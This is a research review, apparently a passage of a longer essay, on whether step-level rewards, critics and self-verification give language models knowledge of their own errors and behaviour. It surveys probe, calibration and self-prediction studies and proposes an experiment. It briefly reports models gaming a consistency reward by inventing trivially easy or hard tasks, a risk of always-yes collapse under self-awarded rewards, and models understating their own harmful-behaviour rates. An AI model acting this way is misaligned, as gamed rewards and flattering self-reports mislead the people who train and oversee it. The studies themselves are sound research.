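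It is unclear how far this applies to language models. The networks in the size comparison had a few million parameters and were trained from scratch, while a pretrained language model has many more dimensions and may have room for both kinds of information. A language model also writes most of the text it later reads. If a critic influenced data collection in the same way, the policy might learn to write traces whose outcomes are easier to predict, but this is speculation.

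### A judgement trained as an output

A value head outputs its estimate as a number, which the policy never has to put into words. When the policy writes a verdict on its solution as ordinary text, rewarding that verdict trains the policy to report on its own work. The gradient passes through all the layers that produce the verdict. To earn the reward reliably, the model has to compute something from the problem and its solution that predicts the result of the answer check.

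The usual reward for a checked verdict asks for less than a value loss does. Suppose the solution is correct with probability q, given everything the model can tell from reading it, and the model answers "correct" with probability g. Its average reward is

$$g q + (1 - g)(1 - q) = 1 - q + g\,(2q - 1)$$

This rises with g if q is above one half and falls if q is below it, so the best strategy is to answer "correct" every time in the first case and never in the second. A solution with a 55% chance of being right gets the same verdict as one with a 95% chance, so the reward does not train the model to distinguish them internally. A value loss does, and so does a reward for stating an accurate probability, like the one that trains the generative critic GenAC.

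Because the verdict comes after the solution, the model can also earn the reward by rereading, even if it noticed nothing wrong while writing. However, the models that Chen and colleagues trained only to judge recovered better from planted mistakes, so practice at judging can change how a model solves problems. A stronger habit of checking could explain this improvement even if the models keep no running estimate of success.

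### Signs of success in the hidden states

Several studies have looked for information about success in the hidden states of language models. None of them varies the process reward, so they show what a policy contains but not whether any of it came from step-level feedback.

In *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) replaced the critic with a linear probe on the policy's hidden states. Their method, POISE, samples two attempts at each problem. The probe takes hidden states from the end of the problem and the end of the reasoning in one attempt, along with the policy's uncertainty about its tokens, and predicts the policy's average reward on the problem. Training uses this prediction as the baseline for the other attempt.

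Each attempt's baseline comes from the other attempt. If it came from the same attempt, signs that the attempt was going well could raise the baseline and cancel part of the reward. In a mathematics experiment with Qwen3-4B, removing this crossover lowered average accuracy from 50.1% to 40.7%.

The team first compared the probe with a separate critic as large as the policy. They tested four policies, from 1.5 to 120 billion parameters, on tasks that included mathematics, coding and following instructions. The probe was competitive and often more accurate. It had the advantage of two inputs that the critic lacked, hidden states from an attempt and the policy's uncertainty. But it was only a linear readout of numbers the policy had already computed. In the mathematics experiment, PPO with a full-size critic that estimated a value at every token reached 49.3%, close to POISE's 50.1%.

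At least for whole problems, a policy seems to have much of the information a critic would learn, even without being trained on a value loss. The team updated the probe throughout training, and its accuracy stayed stable. This suggests that the policy's hidden states remained informative as the policy improved, but not that training on outcomes made them clearly more informative. The experiment wasn't designed to test for that effect, and the probe predicts success on a problem, not whether a particular step is wrong.

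*Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025) tests how early in a model's reasoning a linear probe can predict whether the final answer will be correct. On 750 easy and 750 hard problems from MATH, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.84 after four tokens of reasoning. The best baseline using the length of the text so far and the uncertainty of the next token reached 0.59 after eight tokens.

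Four tokens are hardly enough for any mathematics, so the probe must be relying mostly on the problem. Qwen3-8B, one of the two models tested, solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones. At those rates, knowing only a problem's group would give an AUROC of about 0.77. Within the groups, where difficulty still varied, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.77 for easy problems and 0.72 for hard ones.

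David also stopped every response after 512 tokens. Reasoning models often need far more on hard problems, so "success" may partly have meant finishing within the limit. He suggests that on hard problems Qwen3-8B often recognises that it is failing but doesn't know how to correct itself. The probe result doesn't support so strong a claim, because a probe could predict failure from the difficulty of the question even if the model hadn't recognised a mistake.

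Later parts of a trace may provide better evidence. Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, measured how much hidden states change from one token to the next, giving more weight to the layers where the most processing seems to happen. In five reasoning models, the changes were generally larger in correct traces than in incorrect ones, especially on mathematics and science questions. The difference was weaker and less consistent in two models not trained for long reasoning. Reasoning training could explain this, but the models also differed in other ways. In some cases, trace length predicted success about as well, but the hidden-state measure still predicted success among traces of similar length.

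### Finding the step that ruined a trace

Step-level feedback should be most useful for locating mistakes, and the study by Subhnil and colleagues tested directly whether hidden states contain that information. They used rollouts to sort the wrong traces of Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters into three types:

- A *capability gap* is unrecoverable from the start, meaning that the estimated chance of success never rises above 0.1.
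- A *PIT* is recoverable at first, but becomes unrecoverable at some step and stays that way.
- A *near miss* remains recoverable at every point tested, although this particular attempt ended in a wrong answer.

In the algebra example, Model A's trace would be a PIT if its chance of success stayed low after the sign error. A failed attempt by Model B would be a near miss if its chance of success stayed above 0.1 throughout.

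The team trained its main probe only on whether final answers were correct, and the probe predicted this slightly better than features of the text did. They counted a wrong trace as missed if, at the final step, the probe gave it at least a 50% chance of being correct.

| Type of wrong trace | Missed at 4 billion parameters | Missed at 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 71.7% | 79.7% |
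| PIT | 71.4% | 81.5% |
| Near miss | 49.0% | 46.6% |

Most traces in the data were correct, so a probe can be well calibrated overall and still miss most of the wrong ones. More surprisingly, the probe was more confident about traces that a single step had ruined than about traces the model could still have saved. After the team controlled for problem difficulty, trace length, the position of the answer and the highest chance of success along the trace, the larger model's PITs were still 12.5 points more likely to be missed than its near misses. For the smaller model the difference was 3.7 points, below the 8-point minimum the team had set in advance. A possible reason is that when a model doesn't detect its own error, the text it writes looks much like the text of a correct trace. The team didn't measure which types the text features missed, so the pattern may not come from the hidden states.

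A second probe reversed this order. It read the same layers, but for wrong traces it was trained on rollout success rates instead of the final result. For the larger model, the first probe ranked a random PIT above a random near miss 76% of the time, and the second did so 40% of the time. The probes also differed in design, so the labels may not be the only cause. But a researcher who had trained only one probe could easily have mistaken its ranking for the model's own evaluation of its work.

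The team then trained a probe on the 4-billion-parameter model's traces to identify the step that made a PIT unrecoverable. The probe's input was the whole trace, including everything after the error. The team compared it with a rule that ignored the content and always chose a step at a fixed fraction of the trace's length. This rule works fairly well because the step that makes a PIT unrecoverable tends to come late, at a median of 70% of the way through. On 2,289 new PITs, the probe came within two steps of the correct step 46.3% of the time, and the length rule did so 46.9% of the time. The probe did not beat the rule in any of ten training runs. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the team tested only a probe that estimated values, and it also did worse than the length rule in every run.

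Subhnil and colleagues mention two problems that could have made their tests miss information in the hidden states. They read the hidden states at only one position per step, and for about half of the traces, the position they used for the final step was in an earlier step. They did not repeat the tests with corrected positions.

The labels were also noisy. The team estimated success from 4 to 16 rollouts at a time and tested only about every second step after the opening. Two sets of rollouts both covered 815 PITs, and 84 of those changed category in the second set. Rollouts were limited to 4,096 tokens, so a correct continuation that needed more would have counted as a failure. Nobody knows how well even a perfect probe could match these labels.

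The team thinks the noisy labels are the bigger problem. Averaging the predictions of five probes beat the length rule by 2.6 points in one version of the experiment, though not clearly in another, so the hidden states may contain some information about where the error is. For now, it is much easier to predict from these models whether an answer is wrong than where the reasoning failed.

### Recognising its own text

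A model that represents its own errors has to treat some text as its own, and models do react differently to text they wrote. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured the entropy of five chat models' next-token predictions as they read their own and each other's answers to the same 20 prompts. Lower entropy means greater certainty, and every model was most certain when reading its own answers. The effect was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion.

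OLMo-3 32B allowed the pair to see when this recognition appears, because its developers released versions from successive stages of training.

| Stage of training | Is the model more certain on its own text than on other models' text? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining only | Essentially no |
| After supervised fine-tuning on example answers | Yes, but only when the text appears as the assistant's reply |
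| After preference training | Yes, also when the text appears as a user's message or without chat formatting |
| After reinforcement learning with outcome rewards | Yes, with a modestly larger difference |

Supervised fine-tuning and the preference training used here are both off-policy, meaning the model learns from a fixed set of texts rather than from what it currently writes. This kind of recognition therefore does not require on-policy training. G. and Lindsey leave open whether on-policy reinforcement learning produces a different kind. The stages also followed one another in a single model, so the small increase at the end could come from further training in general rather than from outcome rewards specifically.

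A token's *surprise* is high if the model had given it a low probability. The researchers added tokens of varying surprise to a text and found that the model became less certain after tokens that were more surprising than expected and more certain after tokens that were less surprising than expected. A model's own text tends to have lower surprise for it than another model's text. Its greater certainty on its own text may therefore come partly from familiarity, without any internal label that marks the text as its own.

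This kind of recognition would not help much in finding errors, because a wrong sign that the model generated with high probability has, by definition, low surprisal. Familiarity could even raise the model's confidence in the lines that follow, which might contribute to models' leniency towards their own solutions.

### Whether the policy uses the information

A probe shows that information is present in the hidden states, but the model's later computations may not use it. Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, argues that reasoning happens mainly in the hidden states, yet treats results from probes alone as only suggestive. Researchers usually follow up with *steering*, in which they change the hidden states along the direction a probe found and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

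This test has so far given little evidence that models use signs of error. Subhnil and colleagues cite a study in which steering two models along a correctness probe's direction produced no consistent gain in accuracy. The researchers interpreted the signal as diagnostic, meaning that it indicates an error but does not help the model avoid one. Steering in the wrong layers or by the wrong amount could also produce a null result, so the finding doesn't rule out that models use such information.

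G. and Lindsey found that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct represented two quantities related to its uncertainty, only one of which had much effect when steered. A probe could read the entropy of the model's predictions clearly from its hidden states, but steering along that representation barely changed the entropy. A probe could also read how surprising the latest token was, and steering towards higher surprise made the model less certain.

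The same model could also often detect when someone else had written the start of its answer. The researchers asked it to pick a food and explain why it was interesting, and in some trials they inserted an opening about haggis. To find out how the model detected the insertion, they replaced the stored internal data for the user's question with data from a question that asked specifically about haggis. The model then stopped reporting the inserted opening. In trials where the model had chosen a food freely, the same replacement made it report an insertion that had not happened. The model was apparently comparing the answer with a plan it had formed while reading the question.

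The replacement worked even when it was made after the answer was complete, just before the model began to assess it. The part of the change that affected the report also lay outside the directions that represented surprise and entropy. The report therefore used a comparison made when the model assessed its answer, rather than the signal that had affected its certainty while it wrote. Training a model to give verdicts on finished solutions could similarly teach it to find an error when asked, without teaching it to detect the error as it writes the next line.

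## Does training on its own errors make a model better at describing itself?

The most direct way to look for a self-model is to ask a model what it will do and then check what it does. Several recent studies have tried this, and some trained the models to predict their own behaviour more accurately. None used a PRM or a critic, but some of the training gave the models far more direct information about their behaviour than step scores do. The results therefore suggest how much self-knowledge to expect from less direct feedback.

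### What models predict about themselves

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar measured the behaviour of twelve models from six developers on nine evaluations. In one of them, the model answers a multiple-choice question correctly and the user then insists on a different option. They recorded how often each model gave in, in each academic subject, and asked the model to predict these rates. They scored the predictions by correlation, so a model did well if it predicted higher rates for the subjects in which it gave in more often. The table shows averages over all nine evaluations, except for the two rows that use a measured record, which cover eight.

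| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, given only a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, given its own measured record in other situations | 0.19 |
| An outside model, given the same record | 0.28 |
| The model, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, given the same questions but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
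| Other models' predictions about themselves, averaged | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | 0.53 |

More information helped, but asking a model about itself rather than about another model did not. The outside model may have been better at reading the record, so Blandfort and Pawar also had six models read one another's records. The correlation averaged 0.24 when a model read its own record and 0.25 when it read another model's. Newer and larger models were no better at describing themselves, although the data are consistent with a small improvement.

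Some behaviours leave little for a model to know privately. To estimate how much of a behaviour is specific to one model, the pair used

$$1 - \left( \frac{r}{c} \right)^2$$

where r is the correlation between the model's rates and the average of the other models' rates, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. The result was about 0.04 for accuracy on general-knowledge subjects, because models mostly find the same subjects hard. It reached 0.97 for agents that have to follow a company's policies. Failure to predict itself there is more telling, although the model saw only the start of each task and had to forecast a long interaction.

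Asking models about "you" instead of AI agents in general had one consistent effect, which was to lower their predicted rates by 15 percentage points on evaluations where a high rate is harmful.

Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models learn about AI assistants from text, and that nothing in training selects for an accurate picture of themselves in particular. This seems right for pretraining. It also seems right for outcome rewards and PRM scores, which reward good reasoning whether or not the model could have predicted it. A reward for checked verdicts is a partial exception because it rewards a model for being right about its own work, but only one solution at a time, and never for knowing how often it makes a certain kind of mistake.

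### Training on a record of the model's behaviour

Blandfort and Pawar also tried to give four models self-knowledge by fine-tuning them on records of their own tendency to say "yes". For example, a model might claim a trait 80% of the time when the claim requires answering "yes" but 60% of the time when it requires answering "no", a gap of 20 points. During training, each model was given a few example questions and had to state how many times out of 100 it would answer "yes" to similar questions.

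All four models became better at predicting their own gaps on new categories of question, but the training also changed those gaps. Gemma-4-31B changed little, and the correlation between its predictions and its behaviour rose from 0.76 to about 0.95, whether measured against its behaviour before or after training. Llama-3.3-70B changed most, and its predictions after training had a correlation of 0.93 with its old behaviour and 0.74 with its new behaviour. The pair conclude that a model trained this way partly describes how it behaved before the training.

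A model can also appear to know itself better because training has made its behaviour more typical and so easier to predict. On a test of demographic bias, Gemma's self-predictions improved by 0.41, but predictions of Gemma based only on other models' behaviour also improved by 0.12, because Gemma had become more typical. The remaining 0.29 might be specific to Gemma. The corresponding figures for the other three models were 0.07 to 0.14, and other evaluations showed no consistent gain.

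What the models learned depended on the kind of question they practised. In another experiment, models were trained to predict a property of their next response to a single prompt, such as its second word. Llama's accuracy on new prompts rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, compared with 43.2% for always giving the most common answer. But its predictions about its behaviour across situations barely improved, with the average correlation rising from 0.18 to 0.19.

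Blandfort and Pawar offer a tentative explanation. When a model reads a prompt, its hidden states already contain information about its next response, so training only has to connect that information to an answer. But no single pass through the network represents a rate across many situations, so the model would have to memorise the rate separately for each kind of situation.

If this is right, it should be easier to teach a model to report its continuation value at a particular prefix than to report a habit. Model A could report a low chance of success after the sign error if its hidden states already reflected that chance. To report that it drops signs in 12 of every 100 long rearrangements, it would need information from many traces. The pair did not test this idea inside the models. The probe experiments support it only partially, because the probes predicted overall success much better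 than they located errors.

### Can practice improve self-description?

Zeng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models on a wider range of questions about themselves. One of their examples shows why such training is needed. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both predicted that adding a short misleading statement to a school-level word problem would not change their answers. When the statement was added, GPT-5.5's answer changed from 623 to 622 in nine of ten trials, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's did so in all ten.

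The team built training data from problems in about 100 public datasets. Another language model suggested changes to the prompts, and the team sampled the target model's answers before and after each change and used the results as labels. A prediction earned up to 1 for accuracy, plus 0.5 for using the required format. The models then answered nine types of question about themselves on datasets not used in training. The skill score is the model's score minus the score of the frequency-based dummy predictor.

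| Model | Skill before training | Skill after training | Share of the improvement due to better predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.007 | 0.092 | 45% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.108 | 0.120 | 88% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.080 | 0.127 | 38% |

The last column is the score before subtracting the dummy's score. The rest of the improvement came from the models giving readable answers more often. Some models had been failing because they ran out of tokens before answering or did not follow the format.

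The gains look even smaller when we separate the types of question. Two types ask for free text, either the model's full response to a prompt or an edit that would change its answer. The dummy predictor automatically scores zero on these, so any success counts as skill. On the other seven types, training raised average skill from −0.104 for Llama, −0.027 for GPT-OSS and −0.013 for Qwen to between −0.002 and 0.000. On average, the trained models did no better than a predictor that uses only how often each result occurs, whatever the question. All three did improve at choosing which of three edits was most likely to change their answer, reaching a skill of 0.07 to 0.11.

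One of the nine question types asks for the model's chance of answering correctly, although the prompt usually shows it the correct answer. This type is the closest to a continuation value. After training on all nine types together, the models' skill on it was between −0.04 and 0.03. After training on this type alone, their skill was between −0.03 and −0.01, so even direct practice did not let them beat the dummy on new datasets.

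Some learning transferred between types of question. Zeng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Llama only to estimate how likely a change to the prompt was to alter its answer, and its aggregate skill rose to 0.070. Supervised fine-tuning on the same type of question lowered it to −0.069, because the model began writing gibberish when asked other types. Reinforcement learning seems to teach a more general ability to answer such questions, but the model may be learning to reason about language models rather than about itself.

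### Rewarding consistent answers

Labelling a model's behaviour requires many samples, so improving the model without labels would take less computation. In *KnowRL*, Kale and Dhami (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to judge the limits of their own knowledge. Each model generates tasks that it rates as feasible or infeasible, then judges each one eight times. The reward is the fraction of judgements that agree with the majority. For example, if six of the eight judgements are "feasible", the reward is 0.75.

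This reward does not depend on whether the model can do the task. A model that called every task feasible would always get a reward of 1. Kale and Dhami noticed models inventing very simple or very complicated tasks to get more agreement, and they added filters to discard some of these tasks.

Kale and Dhami tested consistency by having the model invent a task of a stated kind and then classify it. Llama's accuracy rose from 33.6% to a peak of 43.1%, and Qwen's from 39.2% to 48.3%. The 28% improvement they report for Llama is relative to its starting score, and the absolute gain was 9.5 percentage points.

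Kale and Dhami also tested the models on 500 answerable and 500 unanswerable questions. Llama's F1 score rose from 56.1 to 63.1 and Qwen's from 62.2 to 68.3. If they calculated F1 for unanswerable questions alone, a model that called every question unanswerable would have scored 66.7. Many of these questions would probably be unanswerable for anyone, so a model could do well without knowing much about its own limits. They also did not compare the models with an outside predictor, so the gains are evidence of more consistent judgements but little evidence of better self-knowledge.

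### A fair outside predictor

Naphade and colleagues found that models do predict themselves better than other models predict them. They gave ten models four tasks and did not allow written reasoning:

- The model predicts a particular word in its next response, such as the fourth.
- It predicts which side it will take in an ethical dilemma after reasoning at length.
- It identifies which of five similarly worded questions produced one of its own responses.
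- It writes clues to a secret word, and a fresh copy of the model guesses the word.

Across the tasks, models predicted their own behaviour significantly better than other models did (p = 0.021). But the other models had not learned from any record of the target's behaviour, so the result shows that a model has information that an uninformed observer lacks. The advantage could disappear if the observer had seen a few thousand of the target's responses.

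A model could also predict the fourth word of its response by starting to produce the response internally. This would give it information that an outside observer doesn't have, even if it had no stored description of itself.

In another experiment, the team fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to begin its responses to 500 questions with randomly chosen words, then asked it what its first word would be. The model often gave the right word, although it had never been trained to answer questions about itself. This could be self-knowledge, but the model may have learned to associate each question with a word and produced that word whenever the question appeared.

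Zeng and colleagues tested how well trained models predicted their own and each other's behaviour. Qwen, the stronger model, predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did. But when they compared Qwen with GPT-OSS, each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model predicted it.

| Model making the prediction | Skill at predicting Qwen | Skill at predicting GPT-OSS |
|---|---|---|
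| Qwen3-8B | 0.129 | 0.085 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.067 | 0.125 |

A comparison in both directions makes it possible to remove differences in general ability. If S(A, B) is model A's score at predicting model B, the average advantage of self-prediction is

$$\Delta = \frac{S(A,A) + S(B,B) - S(A,B) - S(B,A)}{2}$$

A model that predicts everything well raises one positive and one negative term in Δ by the same amount, so its general ability cancels out. If one model is easier to predict than the other, that difference cancels out too. For Qwen and GPT-OSS, Δ is (0.129 + 0.125 − 0.067 − 0.085) / 2 = 0.051. A weak model can have some private knowledge of itself even if a stronger model predicts it better, so Qwen's success at predicting Llama doesn't rule out an advantage for Llama.

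Even a positive Δ could come from a model's similarity to itself. None of these studies used an outside predictor that was very similar to the target, equally able and given as much data about the target's behaviour. The models that read each other's records in *Strangers to Themselves* had nearly equivalent data, but they came from different families.

### Has anyone compared the training methods?

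A limited search found no study that compares how models describe themselves after training on outcomes alone with how they do so after adding a PRM, a critic or a self-verification reward. It did find two partial comparisons.

The closer of the two is about *calibration*. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. In *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) started from a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They trained one version with GRPO on outcome rewards and another with their method, RLCM, which adds a reward based on several points in each trace.

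At each point, the software stops the reasoning and makes the model answer several times. The fraction of correct answers is the chance of success if the model has to answer immediately, which can be lower than the continuation value. A probe on the model's hidden states predicts this chance. The reward for the whole trace is

$$R = R_{\text{ans}} + \lambda \left( \bar{C}_{+} - \bar{C}_{-} \right)$$

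R_ans is 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one, and λ sets the weight of the extra reward. C̄₊ is the probe's average prediction at points where at least half of the forced answers were correct, and C̄₋ is its average at the other points. If these averages are 0.7 and 0.5, the trace gets an extra 0.2λ. Training the probe does not change the policy's weights, but the reward is higher for traces in which the probe can better separate the two groups of points.

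Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, so lower is better. These figures are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 54.3% | 0.101 |
| Outcome rewards only | 62.1% | 0.130 |
| RLCM | 61.8% | 0.091 |

The model trained with the extra reward was about as accurate as the one trained on outcomes alone, and it was better calibrated. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was also lower on tests of coding, science and logic, although the training problems were mostly mathematical. But on AMC, one of the mathematics benchmarks, its ECE was higher, at 0.070 compared with 0.045.

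Wang, Zuo and colleagues found that average expected calibration error (ECE) rose after outcome training because of underconfidence, mainly on the easier MATH problems. A version of ECE that counts only overconfidence stayed at about 0.065. Overconfidence did increase on the two AIME competitions, but the averages don't fully fit their description of overconfidence as the main problem with outcome rewards.

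This result is the best available evidence that feedback from the middle of a trace can improve information about success more than outcome training does. However, the confidence came from a probe, not the model's own statements, and the team didn't compare the probe with an outside predictor. RLCM also uses extra answer checks at every stopping point, so its advantage could come from having more outcomes.

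*To Mix or To Merge* (2026), which covers reinforcement learning on several kinds of task, provides the other partial comparison. As outcome training made the models better at solving problems, they also tended to get better at judging a final answer without seeing the reasoning, but they sometimes got worse at judging a full chain of reasoning. This suggests that outcome rewards can fail to teach models to judge reasoning. Step-level feedback might help, but the experiment did not test that.

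### An experiment that could decide the question

A clean test would train copies of one base model on the same problems under four regimes:

- **Outcome only:** GRPO with an answer check.
- **PRM:** the same answer check, plus scores for the validity of each step.
- **Critic:** the same answer check, with a value head whose loss updates the policy's own layers.
- **Self-verification:** the same answer check, plus a reward for checked verdicts. Self-awarded rewards would risk the always-yes collapse that Dash and colleagues saw.

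If one copy of a model learns faster than another, it will be more accurate after the same number of answer checks, so no single comparison can match the copies on both accuracy and number of checks. Researchers could save each copy at regular intervals and compare the copies twice, once after equal numbers of answer checks and once at equal accuracy. The number of checks should include any on rollouts used to label steps. Each training regime also needs at least two runs, because runs of the same regime can differ by chance.

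The researchers would then take 500 prefixes from the untrained base model's traces and give every copy the same ones. At each prefix, they would ask the copy to estimate its chance of reaching the correct answer and to pick its most likely next mistake from a fixed list, with options such as a sign error, an arithmetic slip or a misread condition. They would ask these questions in a separate session to keep them from affecting the rollouts. All copies would first practise the answer format on unrelated questions, since better formatting explained much of the improvement in Zeng and colleagues' experiments.

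Sampling 64 continuations from each prefix would give an estimate of the copy's chance of success with a standard error of at most 0.063. The score for the copy's first answer, its predicted chance of success, would be the squared difference from this estimate. For the second answer, its predicted mistake, human graders would label the first new mistake in each failed continuation, and the score would be the fraction of those mistakes that match the prediction. A baseline would always predict the copy's average success rate and most common mistake.

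Suppose two copies behave like Model A and Model B after the sign error, with success rates of 0.05 and 0.4. If both predict 0.2, they may understand the error but not their own response to it. If each predicts its own rate, they have information about their own tendency to recover. Prefixes where the copies' success rates differ by at least 0.3, well above the measurement error, would therefore be the most useful.

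The test should have two stages. In the first, the copies answer without seeing a record of their rollouts. In the second, each copy learns from a record of its own rollouts at other prefixes, and every other copy learns from the same record to serve as an outside predictor. This training should update a small set of added weights that the researchers switch off during rollouts, so that it doesn't change the behaviour the models are trying to predict. Copies from the same regime but different training runs would be the hardest outside predictors to beat, because they are the most similar. The comparison with outside predictors is necessary because Chen and colleagues found that practice at judging also helps with another model's solutions.

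| Result at equal accuracy | Position it would support |
|---|---|
| All regimes give equally accurate self-predictions | Denser feedback may speed up learning but adds no usable self-knowledge |
| Denser feedback improves predictions about oneself and other copies equally | It teaches general skill at judging reasoning |
| Denser feedback improves self-predictions more, but an outside predictor with the record does equally well | It adds a self-model without privileged access |
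| Denser feedback increases a copy's advantage over outside predictors with the same record | It adds privileged access to facts about the copy itself |
| Only self-verification improves the stated predictions | Practice at reporting matters more than detail about steps |
| Probes improve but stated predictions do not | The information is present, but the model has not learned to report it |

A critic might improve a model's estimates of success without helping it name its next mistake, while a PRM trained on the model's own steps might do the reverse. With two runs per regime, one round of testing would need 256,000 continuations. That should be feasible for a model of about 7 billion parameters, though labelling the mistakes would probably be harder.
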